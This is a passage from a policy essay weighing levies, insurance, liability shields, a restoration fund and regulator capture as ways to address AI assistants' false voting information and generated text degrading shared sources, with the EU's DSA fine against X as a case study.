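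A simpler levy would be based on measured performance. A state could charge a company $100,000 for each percentage point by which its assistant's rate of false answers about voting procedure exceeds 1 percent. A company with a 12 percent rate would owe $1.1 million and could cut the bill by making its assistant more accurate. Charging companies for what their products tell people would raise First Amendment problems. A flat fee on all large developers would be easier to defend because it wouldn't depend on their products' answers, but it wouldn't reward accuracy.

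Private insurance works best where the victims and their losses are easy to identify. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) notes that insurers are already testing policies for financial losses from chatbots' invented answers. Complex harms that spread gradually, such as environmental decline, now exceed what insurance markets can cover. Damage to public knowledge resembles these harms, with the further problem that a liability insurer pays only when somebody has a claim.

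More liability can also make insurance wasteful. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability for AI would often make companies insure injuries that victims' health policies already cover, and that customers would pay for both through higher prices. This objection is serious for physical injuries but weak for damage to an encyclopedia, because readers don't have insurance against unreliable information.

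Governments could also combine the two approaches by protecting companies from lawsuits if they accept oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise competing private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that joined and met the standards would be protected from tort suits over its users' misuse of its models. Ball aims mainly to prevent physical harm and property loss, though he would let legislators add other harms.

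Protecting certified companies from tort liability would work poorly for public knowledge. Companies face so little tort liability for harming it that they would have almost no reason to seek the protection. Depending on how broadly legislators defined "misuse", the protection could also block claims against companies whose users fill a shared source with generated text. Companies would have more reason to seek certification if it protected them from penalties that a legislature had first created.

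### A restoration fund

A restoration fund could link a regulator's finding to the repair of the damage. In the wrong-answers case, the regulator would test the assistant against official sources and tell the company about any errors. If the company did not fix them within a few days, the regulator would issue a finding, which the company could challenge in court. The finding would require the company to correct the answers, notify users who had received the wrong ones and pay for any further repairs. The company could identify those users from its conversation records. A message to 40,000 people a week before registration closes could still allow many of them to vote, while a lawsuit the following year would be too late.

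The fund should be separate from the government's budget. DSA fines go into the EU's general budget, so X's €120 million fine is not reserved for researchers or better public information. Tran discusses pooled schemes for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents, but these compensate injured people. Superfund is a closer model because taxes on the oil and chemical industries help pay to clean up sites where the responsible company is missing or bankrupt.

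An industry fund of that kind would suit the flooded-source case, since editors seldom know whose model wrote a passage. If ten developers each paid $500,000 a year, the $5 million could buy detection tools, expert checks and support for volunteers. A careful developer would pay as much as a careless one, which is somewhat unfair, but tracing each sentence to its developer would probably cost more than correcting it. An independent board with no power to remove text could distribute the money, and it should publish its grants and let applicants challenge refusals.

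### Capture, censorship and weak enforcement

A regulator may come to serve the companies it oversees. AI companies have more technical staff than most governments, and they take part in writing the rules. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder for the government to stop the release of a dangerous model. Ball doubts, partly for political reasons, that a single central regulator would work well, and prefers competing private bodies. But companies choose and pay these bodies, so they may favour lenient ones unless the government supervises the bodies closely.

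Public testing is a better safeguard for accuracy about voting. If a regulator publishes its questions after each round, universities and journalists can repeat the test and expose a lenient result. Giving outsiders the right to go to court would also help, as it did in the Dutch case against Meta.

The opposite fear is that a regulator will be too eager to control speech. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) describes the fine as likely to raise tensions with the White House. Later that month, the State Department imposed visa bans on four campaigners and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the DSA, accusing all five of seeking to censor Americans.

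The X decision is weak evidence of censorship, because it concerned a misleading badge and missing data and did not require X to remove any opinion. But Article 34 is broad enough to justify some concern, since almost any heated argument affects civic discourse and a platform that fears a large fine may remove lawful posts. As with suits by attorneys general, the safest course is to penalise only failures to test or disclose and checkable errors about voting.

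The record best supports the objection that enforcement is weak. The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023 and issued the fine two years later. According to Bloomberg Law, the fine was lower than expected and did not take into account Elon Musk's revenue from businesses such as space and infrastructure. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission did not approve X's compliance plan until July 2026. Many election campaigns could begin and end in that time.

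Deadlines like those set by Brazil's electoral court would help more than larger fines. The DSA lets the Commission order temporary measures in urgent cases before proving a breach, but the Commission does not appear to have used this power to correct voting information before an election.
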